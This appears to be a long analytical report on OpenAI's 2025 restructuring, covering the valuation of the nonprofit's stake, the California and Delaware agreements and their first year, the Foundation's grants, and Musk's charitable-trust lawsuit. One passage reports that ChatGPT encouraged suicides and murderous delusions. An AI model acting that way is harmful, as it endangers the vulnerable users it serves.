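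By the time OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May, the company had dropped the part of the plan that the petitioners disliked most. The lawyers could therefore write, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the nonprofit would stay in control and that nobody was contemplating a "conversion". Lovely pointed out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that the petitioners had correctly described the plan as it stood in April. Still, the change weakened their case, since a charity can't expect payment for control it keeps.

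#### The comparison with health care

OpenAI's lawyers also rejected the comparison with health care, arguing that the actions of the 1990s relied on section 5914, which covers only health facilities. They were right that Bonta had no such power to withhold consent from an AI lab. But California enacted section 5914 in 1996, too late to explain the Blue Cross settlement, although the state did have other powers over health plans. Blue Cross had also said that it was not converting, because a nonprofit still controlled the business, but the regulator made it pay anyway.

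The lawyers preferred a comparison with Mozilla, the foundation that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla is a fair example of a charity that advances its mission through a business, but it is little help with valuation because the foundation didn't have to divide the company with outside investors.

#### The charity's old share of the profits

The petitioners complained that the capped-profit structure left the nonprofit with almost nothing. Citing press reports, they wrote that Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it reached a cap, apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2% in the meantime. OpenAI replied that in 2019 the nonprofit had received fair value for the assets it transferred, based on an independent valuation. It got a capped stake of its own, on top of its right to whatever remained after everyone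 else had reached their caps.

The petitioners' complaint could weaken their own case. If the caps on investors' returns were so high that the charity would probably never collect anything, its old claim was worth little, and ordinary shares might be an improvement. The petitioners could answer that the comparison shouldn't start from a bad bargain made in 2019, and that the charity deserves compensation for the technology and staff it gave up. That would require reopening the 2019 valuation, which the public has never seen.

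#### Directors' duties in the new company

The petitioners had a stronger argument about the directors' duties. Delaware law lets large shareholders, but not an attorney general, sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. According to Lovely, legal scholars could not find any case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission. OpenAI's old company agreement, by contrast, put the mission ahead of profit.

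OpenAI answered that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors at any time. But as Lovely noted, the threat of dismissal doesn't change directors' legal duties while they are in office. The two attorneys general evidently saw the problem too, because they later made OpenAI put the mission first in safety decisions.

### The revised plan

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control and that the capped shares would become ordinary stock. Altman told staff that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". The nonprofit would become a big shareholder, "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors".

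Keeping the nonprofit in charge did not alarm investors. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that, from the company's point of view, "nothing has really changed". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try in November 2023, but the outcome supports his point more than refutes it.

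That September, OpenAI's chair announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). At the closing in October, the Foundation received 26%, which Taylor valued at about $130 billion. It's unclear whether the review increased the charity's share, as a review did in the Blue Cross case, because the December 2024 plan gave no percentage to compare with.

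### Comparing the old claim with the new stake

Suppose that V is the total value OpenAI's business eventually has to share out, and C is the most that everyone except the charity could collect under the caps. Under the old structure the charity received what was left, V − C, or roughly nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new one it receives 26% of everything, 0.26V. The two are equal when:

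V − C = 0.26V

0.74V = C

V = C/0.74

Above that value the old claim pays more, and below it the new stake does.

OpenAI has not published C, so the table assumes it is $370 billion. The two claims are then equal when the whole company is worth $500 billion, which is its value if 26% is worth $130 billion.

| Assumed total value (V) | Old claim (V − C) | New stake (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
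| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $630 billion | $260 billion |
| $2,000 billion | $1,630 billion | $520 billion |

The new stake protects the charity if OpenAI does badly, but leaves it with much less if OpenAI does extremely well. Extreme success matters more here than in most companies because it was the reason for the cap.

Uncertainty about V also makes the old claim more valuable. Suppose that C is still $370 billion, but OpenAI has an equal chance of being worth nothing or $1,000 billion. Its average value is $500 billion, so the new stake is worth $130 billion on average. The old claim pays $630 billion half the time, which averages $315 billion. The old claim worked like a stock option, whose value can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. An adviser who simply subtracted C from OpenAI's current valuation would therefore have undervalued the old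 claim.

#### How large the capped claims were

If the $92 billion cap on Microsoft's profits is right, Microsoft and the 2019 investors together could collect a little over $100 billion. If there were no other capped claims, the charity would have done better under the old structure at any total value above roughly $140 billion.

But employees and later investors held other claims, which could easily have been larger. A cap of seven times on the $40 billion SoftBank round would have added $280 billion by itself. So the public figures can't show whether the charity got a good price.

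Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in the new company was worth about $135 billion at the October valuation, with no cap. Its old claim could never pay more than $92 billion, so on these figures Microsoft gained from the exchange. It also gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A reviewer has to look at all these terms together, because a side contract can offset what a charity gains in shares.

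The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He is right if C was small. Calling the restructuring "theft" assumes that it was, but nobody outside the deal has seen the figure.

### What the sum leaves out

#### Control

Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, so an adviser would normally add a premium for it. The Foundation kept its power to appoint directors, so it shouldn't be paid for that. But it gave up direct management of the business and an agreement that put its mission ahead of profit, and V − C includes nothing for either.

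It also leaves out the charity's rights over AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI had committed that any AGI it built would belong to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. That right would be hard to price, but given the charity's purpose, it may have been its most valuable asset.

#### Dilution

Assuming a fixed 26% stake makes the new structure look too generous, because the Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues shares to someone else. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* explains that the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 included the $122 billion of new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen to about 22.3%. That stake would still have been worth about $190 billion, well above the October figure. Dilution at a good price doesn't make a shareholder poorer, but it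 reduces their share of later gains.

New investors would also have cost the charity money under the old structure, since each one would have added another capped claim. If OpenAI had raised the same $122 billion with a cap of five times, C would have risen by $610 billion, from the assumed $370 billion to $980 billion. The charity's old claim would then be worth more than a 22.3% stake only if OpenAI was worth more than about $1.26 trillion.

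This is perhaps OpenAI's best financial argument. A lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars can issue so many capped claims that little remains for the charity. OpenAI's lawyers added that many investors had declined to invest under the old structure. Lovely contrasted this with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling. Both accounts may be true, since the investors in that round expected the structure to change.

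#### The warrant

The Foundation's warrant gives back some of the upside it lost, but only if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI says the number of extra shares grows with the price, but hasn't published the formula. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at over $5 trillion. Up to that point, the Foundation gains only in proportion to its stake, whereas under its old claim it would have received everything above the caps.

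The Foundation has since put a value on these rights. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant, the warrant was about 16% of the total. This figure is only a rough estimate, because the warrant's true value depends on how likely OpenAI is to become worth several times what any company in 2025 was expected, at its founding, to be worth.

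#### The timing of payments

The charity's old claim would have paid out last, after investors and employees had reached their caps. The petitioners cited internal projections that OpenAI would make no profit until 2029, so the charity might have waited decades. At an assumed discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar received in 15 years is worth about 24 cents today.

The Foundation can sell shares much sooner, especially if OpenAI goes public. It probably can't rely on dividends, because OpenAI reportedly expects that between 2026 and 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in. Each sale reduces the Foundation's share of any later gains, though its Class N shares preserve its control.

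The Foundation doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year because, despite its name, it isn't legally a private foundation, the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. Its shareholding made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It gave only about $41 million in grants in 2025, about one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Observer (2026) reported that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

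### Musk's bid as a price signal

In February 2025, Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and Altman immediately rejected the offer. The petitioners thought the bid set a minimum price, because a charity shouldn't transfer its assets for less than someone has offered to pay for them.

OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's offer a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor" and cited press coverage that described it as a spoiler. Musk's lawyers had said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that even a genuine bid would be irrelevant, since the nonprofit was keeping control and had nothing for sale.

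A rival's bid is a poor measure of value. Musk may have bid high to remove a competitor, or low because he expected to negotiate. He was also bidding for control, which the Foundation later kept. But the offer made it hard for OpenAI to give the nonprofit a stake worth, say, $40 billion without a very good explanation.

The Foundation's final stake was worth more than Musk's $97.4 billion bid but was a smaller share of the company. The bid equaled about 32% of the $300 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI that spring, while the Foundation received 26% in October. The Foundation also kept control and got the warrant, so it probably did better than if it had accepted the bid.

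### How the two states judged fairness

The Delaware Department of Justice examined whether the restructuring treated the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The department had its own financial adviser, so it didn't have to rely on the bankers who advised OpenAI's board. That mattered because nearly all the directors who approved the deal on the nonprofit's behalf also joined the new company's board.

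California received formal notice of the deal on 10 and 13 October 2025 and signed its agreement on 27 October. Attorney General Bonta's office had been asking questions since the previous year; two weeks alone would have been very short for a deal of this size. In the agreement, the Attorney General relies on the restructuring being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. This is weaker than a state finding that the charity got a full price, let alone the best available one.

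Neither state's document gives the value of the charity's old claim, the total of the capped claims or the range that the advisers considered fair, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. California did protect itself against bad information by making its promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

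## The 2025 agreement with California and Delaware, and its first year

Both attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his in a six-page memorandum of understanding, which his office and OpenAI's charity signed on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. Each document contains about twenty substantive terms, most of which appear in both.

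### Control and mission

The Foundation keeps its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and its veto over major changes, for as long as it holds its Class N shares. It can also dismiss directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors would currently struggle to use this power. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other votes would have to be in favour. Microsoft could block the removal by not voting. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But each time the company issues shares to new investors, the Foundation's percentage falls and a removal gets a little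 easier.

The company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's. The agreement doesn't prevent the Foundation from changing its mission, because it guarantees only that the wording in the certificate will remain "as of" the restructuring. The Foundation must warn California before consenting to a change in the company's mission, but not before changing its own. Since the two must match, California would probably hear about both changes.

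OpenAI Group also has to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. But according to Not For Private Gain, the Charter's stop-and-assist promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

Under the certificate of incorporation, directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The agreement cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board manages a company.

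The rule's effect therefore depends on which issues count as safety and security. The agreement includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but doesn't otherwise define the category. Suppose OpenAI Group's board is considering whether to lobby against a state safety law. The directors must ignore what the law would cost investors if this is a safety issue, but must consider it if this is an ordinary business issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. It could also be unclear whether the rule applies to decisions about how much computing power to give safety researchers, or to a contract that commits OpenAI to a release date.

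In a September 2025 letter quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". They wrote after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. The California agreement has one sentence on such harms, in which OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others but doesn't name any measures.

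### Information and advance notice

The Foundation has a right to use OpenAI Group's research, technology and staff for free, and OpenAI Group can't end that right without the Foundation's consent. But any access to advanced research and intellectual property must preserve the value of that property. The Foundation could probably use this right to have scientists study an unreleased model, but it would have more trouble using it to publish how the model works.

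At least once a year, the company must also publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Delaware law only requires PBCs to send their shareholders a statement every two years, and they need not publish it.

California's attorney general gets more frequent information in private. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company four times a year, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda in advance and supply timely information about its operations. This makes it easier for the office to keep track of OpenAI between crises, although the office still has to know what to ask.

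The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

The 21 days start only once the attorney general has all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use up the time by sending a vague letter. He can't veto a change, so if he objects, he has 21 days to either talk OpenAI out of it or go to court. Going public isn't on the list, so OpenAI Group could do it without this notice unless it also changed control or the Class N rights.

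The attorney general may hire outside experts to review the changes that require 21 days' notice, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost. This helps because small charity offices can't afford investment bankers. But the Foundation doesn't have to pay for other reviews, so if Bonta wanted engineers to check OpenAI's safety testing, his office would have to find the money elsewhere. And because the Foundation pays rather than the company, the money comes from assets held for the public.

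### What each state obtained

According to Not For Private Gain's notes, most of the California terms have matching paragraphs in Delaware's statement, including the public reports, the meetings, the 21 days' notice and the payment for experts. California also got everything on the Delaware Department of Justice's own list of its main commitments.

California's main addition was a promise that OpenAI would keep both headquarters in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) presents this promise alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety. The concession may have been valuable, because OpenAI executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave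 if the state sued. OpenAI's presence in California also makes it easier for Bonta's successors to claim authority over it. But the promise is subject to the directors' duties and their ability to advance the mission, so a board that thought the mission required a move could still propose one.

California's document is a contract signed by both sides, and Delaware's is a statement by its attorney general that she won't object if OpenAI meets her conditions. According to Obsolete, both attorneys general made their decisions depend on those conditions and kept the right to go to court. If OpenAI broke a promise, California could sue under the contract, while Delaware would more naturally rely on the directors' fiduciary duties, which it already enforces.

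### What a court could enforce

Disputes about the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both sides accepted that court's authority, so OpenAI can't delay a case by arguing that California should have sued it elsewhere because it is a Delaware charity. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent.

California Attorney General Bonta gave up very little. He agreed not to object to the restructuring but reserved all his rights, and the agreement doesn't affect other litigation. He was therefore free to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack a year later.

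The agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. It could have set a fine for each month a report was late, or given the Foundation extra shares if the company broke a term. Instead, the attorney general would have to prove a breach and ask a judge for a remedy, most likely an order to do what OpenAI had promised. Such an order might get a late report published, but the prospect of one wouldn't deter a company of OpenAI's size.

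He could also argue that his promise not to object no longer applies, because it depended on OpenAI giving him complete and accurate information. This threat was powerful before the deal closed, but it is weaker now that investors hold ordinary shares and have put in many billions of dollars relying on them.

The agreement is between California's attorney general and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, even though many of the terms describe what the company will do. If the company failed to publish a required report, California would probably have to sue the Foundation for not making the company comply. The Foundation could hardly claim to be powerless, since it can replace the company's directors.

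The agreement excludes any other understandings, so it doesn't cover promises that OpenAI made elsewhere. When it restructured, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to AI resilience, meaning work that prepares society for the risks of AI. The agreement doesn't include that promise or require the Foundation to spend any particular amount.

#### Dates and opinions

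A judge could check dates and a few documents to settle some disputes, such as whether the Foundation gave 21 days' notice, whether the company published a report this year, and whether the two certificates state the same mission.

Other terms depend on someone's judgment. A court would have to decide whether a report "demonstrates" progress, or whether a conflict-of-interest policy is "robust". The agreement lets OpenAI's own boards judge the Foundation's need for support and the independence of the company's directors.

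The rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions is the hardest to enforce, because it concerns their reasons. Two directors could vote for the same release, one because people need the product and the other because it would benefit investors, and only the second would break the rule. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the safety committee to write down its reasons for each important decision. The committee could still record false reasons, but it would have to keep them consistent with emails, test results and what everyone present remembered.

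### Gains and losses, according to the critics

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission", but also a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

The campaigners considered the safety rule and the committee's power to halt a release the most important gains. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, described them to Lovely as "silver linings". Todor Markov, another former employee, told Lovely the result was better than he had expected. Markov thought the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap between the two boards, because it gave the attorneys general a continuing means of enforcement.

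The campaigners even thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before. The attorneys general have less authority over the business because the charity no longer manages it directly. But they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings, whereas previously they had broad powers they seldom used.

But critics objected that the charity had lost direct management and its special claim to AGI. They also regretted that profit can again compete with the mission in decisions that don't involve safety. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that it would have been difficult for OpenAI to go public while the charity kept its claim to AGI.

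The campaigners also worried about the Foundation's warrant, which requires the share price to rise tenfold in 15 years, or about 17% a year. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to hurry, even though its committee can delay a model. The incentive is probably weak in a decision about one release, because a delay of a few weeks would hardly affect the share price 15 years later. It would matter more if the committee were considering a slowdown of several years.

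Obsolete called the agreement a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. Lovely argued that the law should have allowed the restructuring only if it advanced the mission better than the existing structure. He thought the decision was really political, because two elected officials had to decide whether to confront one of the most powerful companies in the world.

OpenAI replies that the restructuring does advance the mission. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". His point about timing is fair, since the charity's old claim to profits might have paid nothing for decades. OpenAI has also said the Foundation will be able to give away more as the company grows, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In Delaware, Jennings said the commitments would let OpenAI keep innovating while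 "reinforcing guardrails".

The two sides are partly comparing the agreement with different things. The critics compare it with the 2019 structure, which was much stricter on paper. The attorneys general had to compare it with what they might have won in court, where judges usually defer to a charity's directors. If they had sued and lost, OpenAI might have gone ahead without any of the twenty terms.

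### The first year, term by term

| Term | First year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control through Class N shares | Kept | The Foundation still holds the power to appoint the company's directors |
| Identical mission | Kept | OpenAI Group's certificate adopts the charity's mission |
| Headquarters in California | Kept | No reported move |
| Second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Kept, about seven weeks before the deadline | Christiano's appointment in September 2026 |
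| Majority of independent directors | Disputed | Some directors run businesses that deal with OpenAI |
| Only the mission counts on safety | Disputed | California accuses OpenAI of putting growth first |
| Measures to protect teenagers and others | Disputed | Several states are suing over harm they blame on ChatGPT |
| Timely information for California | Disputed | Bonta complains of unanswered questions; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
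| Annual public report | Unclear | The agreement sets no publication date or format |
| Meetings with the attorney general | Not publicly known | They take place in private |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | Not publicly known | The agreement doesn't require publication of notices |
| Free research and staff for the Foundation | Not publicly known | The agreement doesn't require public accounts of this support |

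The Delaware Department of Justice describes the promise as requiring at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board. Christiano and Kolter clearly fit that description, which removes some of the doubt about whether a newcomer like Christiano could meet the requirement.

Whether most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent depends on who judges their independence. The company had eight directors when the restructuring closed. Altman, as an employee, could not count as independent. Obsolete pointed to possible conflicts for three others, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its success. If those three are also excluded, only four of the eight were independent, which isn't a majority. Larry Summers has since left, while David Vélez and Robin Vince have joined.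 By the same strict test, five of the nine directors would now be independent, but only if neither new director's bank has dealings with OpenAI that could affect his judgement. The agreement lets the company's board decide which directors are independent, so a challenge would be difficult even if the critics are right.

*OpenAI Report Card* concluded after a year that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The campaigners had already complained to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure did not sufficiently safeguard independent oversight. They also criticised OpenAI for dissolving four safety-focused teams in about two years. The most recent was its Preparedness team, which it dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

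The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to keep any of those teams, so dissolving them wasn't a breach in itself. A company can also move safety work to other teams without abandoning it. The closures would matter legally if they left nobody to warn the safety committee about a dangerous experiment. After the attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with changes including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners replied that OpenAI's own reforms were still voluntary.

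In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had proposed tests that went further than the agreement. It called for the Foundation to appoint a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano's experience in AI safety is about as relevant as anyone's. It also called for the Foundation to have a chief executive who was independent of the company and understood AI safety. In March 2026 the Foundation was still looking for an executive director and described the job as overseeing grants, according to WTOP.

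The campaigners asked OpenAI to explain when it would stop competing and help another lab, and to publish the terms of the warrant. The full formula remains unpublished. The campaigners also hoped the annual report would cover how directors who sit on both boards manage their two sets of duties. It's unclear whether OpenAI Group has published a report intended to satisfy the agreement. Since the agreement doesn't specify what the report must measure, the company could argue that almost any long account of its products and research is enough.

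### The Foundation's spending

The Foundation's grants in 2025 were about 0.025% of its $167 billion in assets, by EconoTimes' figures. The comparison is a little unfair for 2025, because the Foundation received its new stake only in late October and can't pay grants with shares it hasn't sold. Its 2025 grants were also more than five times the $7.6 million it gave in 2024. The 2024 total included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

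Nearly all the 2025 money came from one programme, which gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the nonprofits' work included technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. These are worthwhile causes, but critics suspected that such grants would also win OpenAI customers and political friends. Lovely had predicted that the charity would largely spend its money on OpenAI services for nonprofits and governments. The grants alone don't prove him right, because nonprofits can teach people to use AI tools other than ChatGPT.

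#### The 5 percent rule

American private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year or face a penalty tax (JawaPos, *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun*, 2026, on Musk's foundation). Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025.

But Ellen Aprill confirms in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Tax law treats private foundations differently mainly because they usually depend on one family or company, while public charities are supposed to have broader support or a more public role.

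Even if the Foundation were a private foundation, it might not owe the full $8.4 billion. The calculation leaves out assets a foundation uses directly for its charitable work, and OpenAI could argue that the Foundation holds its shares to control the lab rather than as an investment, though the IRS might disagree. The limit on stock ownership would be a more serious problem. A private foundation and its insiders generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them, so the Foundation might have to sell part of its stake.

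A minimum payout also doesn't ensure that the money reaches independent charities. Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, about 2.5% of its $16 billion in assets. More than three-quarters of the donated money went to another nonprofit he founded, which runs a school in Texas. A foundation can make up a shortfall the following year, so a low payout in one year doesn't necessarily break the rule.

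#### The $1 billion pledge

In March 2026, the Foundation pledged $1 billion for medical research, including work on Alzheimer's disease, and for programmes on AI's effects on jobs and on children's mental health. Part of the money is for AI resilience, including preparation for biological threats.

The Foundation seems to have made good progress on this pledge. In December, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out hundreds of millions. The $1 billion is over twenty times its grants for all of 2025, but only about 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets.

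The amount doesn't show how well the money serves the Foundation's purpose. A grant for Alzheimer's research that uses AI fits the AGI mission fairly well if it spreads the technology's benefits, but a charity set up to make AGI go well can't fulfil that duty by funding medicine alone. Not For Private Gain warned of a possible conflict of interest over AI resilience in particular, because good safety research might expose expensive problems in OpenAI's models. The Foundation chose OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to run that programme. He knows the technology well, but an outsider would find it easier to fund research that embarrassed the company.

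The Foundation hasn't set a timetable for the $25 billion it promised in October 2025. Spending the money would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, or three years if the Foundation paid out 5% of its 2025 assets annually.

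## Suing for breach of charitable trust: Musk v. OpenAI

The 2025 agreement did not affect other people's lawsuits, so the case Elon Musk had filed against OpenAI on 5 August 2024 in the federal court in Oakland, California, continued. Because Bonta refused to let him sue in the public's name, Musk had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

### What Musk claimed

By November 2024 Musk's complaint contained 26 claims, many of them about competition law. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later split the case in two and took the claims about the charity first. Three of them mattered at trial:

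- Breach of charitable trust: Musk said he had given money for a specific charitable purpose, and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had used it to build a closed, for-profit business. He had to prove that he intended to create a trust, that it covered identifiable property and that its purpose was charitable. He then had to prove that they broke its terms.
- Unjust enrichment: Musk had to show that the defendants received a benefit at his expense and that it would be unjust for them to keep it.
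- Aiding and abetting: Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders to breach their duties. He had to prove that Microsoft actually knew about the breach and gave substantial help. A suspicion that something was wrong would not be enough.

Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust rather than to himself, and he wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman off the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The $150 billion was more than the value of the Foundation's entire stake in the company when the restructuring closed.

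### How much he gave

Reports of Musk's donations differ by several million dollars. Fortune (2025) put them at around $45 million, and the judge wrote in March 2025 that "$44+ million" was undisputed. In January 2026, she put the total at approximately $38 million (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The later figure is better because she had seen much more evidence by then and it comes with a breakdown. Musk paid $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. If the rest was all quarterly payments, he made about five of them.

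Musk gave a little over a quarter of the $137 million in cash donations that OpenAI says it received. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, roughly 3,500 times the amount Musk gave.

### The judge refuses to freeze the restructuring

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit until the trial ended. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win, that without the order he will suffer harm that money can't repair, that denying the order would hurt him more than granting it would hurt the defendant, and that the order would serve the public interest.

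On 4 March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Musk had no gift agreement to support his claim, only emails and social media posts. In one exchange from June 2015, Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all". The judge found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of proving a trust a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

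The judge was much closer to Musk on the public interest. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public. She also agreed that using the public's money, through tax deductions, to pay for a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm." She offered an early trial on this claim in autumn 2025, but it didn't start until the following spring. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, considered the decision a win for Musk even though she refused the injunction, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025).

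In the same order, the judge dismissed a self-dealing claim that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had also worked for him, had brought under section 5233. Musk had left the board in 2018 and Zilis in 2023, and the claim failed because neither was still a director, officer or member. The judge did not consider whether any self-dealing had taken place.

### A donor gets into court

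In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the remaining claims in its favour without a trial. It argued, among other things, that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The judge rejected both arguments on 15 January 2026.

The dispute about standing depended on which edition of the Restatement of Trusts California courts follow. The Restatement is a summary of American trust law that courts often rely on. The 2012 edition allows the person who creates a charitable trust to sue to enforce it, which the 1959 edition did not. California's Supreme Court relied on the 1959 edition in *Holt*, but Gonzalez Rogers found that the state's courts now use the 2012 edition.

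She also had a California precedent. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, under terms that required the money to move to another medical school if the university didn't meet the conditions. The donor complained that the university had failed to appoint a qualified person, and the court let it sue even though the attorney general could have done so. Unlike that donor, which had written terms, Musk had to piece his together from emails.

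OpenAI also objected that Musk's gifts had not come directly from him. He had given first through YC.org, which collected money for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to this kind of fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund on where to send it.

OpenAI cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court refused to let a donor sue his fund over excessive fees. The judge distinguished the case because Pinkert was complaining about how the fund treated the money, whereas Musk was complaining about what the charity did after the fund had followed his advice. If donors lost standing by using an intermediary, she wrote, a large number of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

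Finally, she held that section 5142, on who may sue over a charity's assets, covers OpenAI because of its ties to California, even though it is incorporated in Delaware. These rulings suggest that donors can do more to enforce a charity's duties than the older cases indicated. But they are one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and the state's courts don't have to follow it.

### Enough evidence for a trial

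Even with standing, Musk had to show that his gifts had created a trust. OpenAI said the gifts were unrestricted. Musk said he had attached terms requiring OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit.

The judge left this question for trial, but she rejected the idea that a donor must add conditions beyond the charity's own mission. A gift for medical research can create a trust even if it goes to a research hospital that would have spent the money on research anyway. This helps donors to charities with a fairly narrow purpose.

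Musk's best evidence about OpenAI's intentions came from Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over during the lawsuit. In September 2017 Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and they assured him they would. In November Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) He added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. But a trustee doesn't breach a trust merely by considering a breach, and Brockman wrote the notes more than a year before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary.

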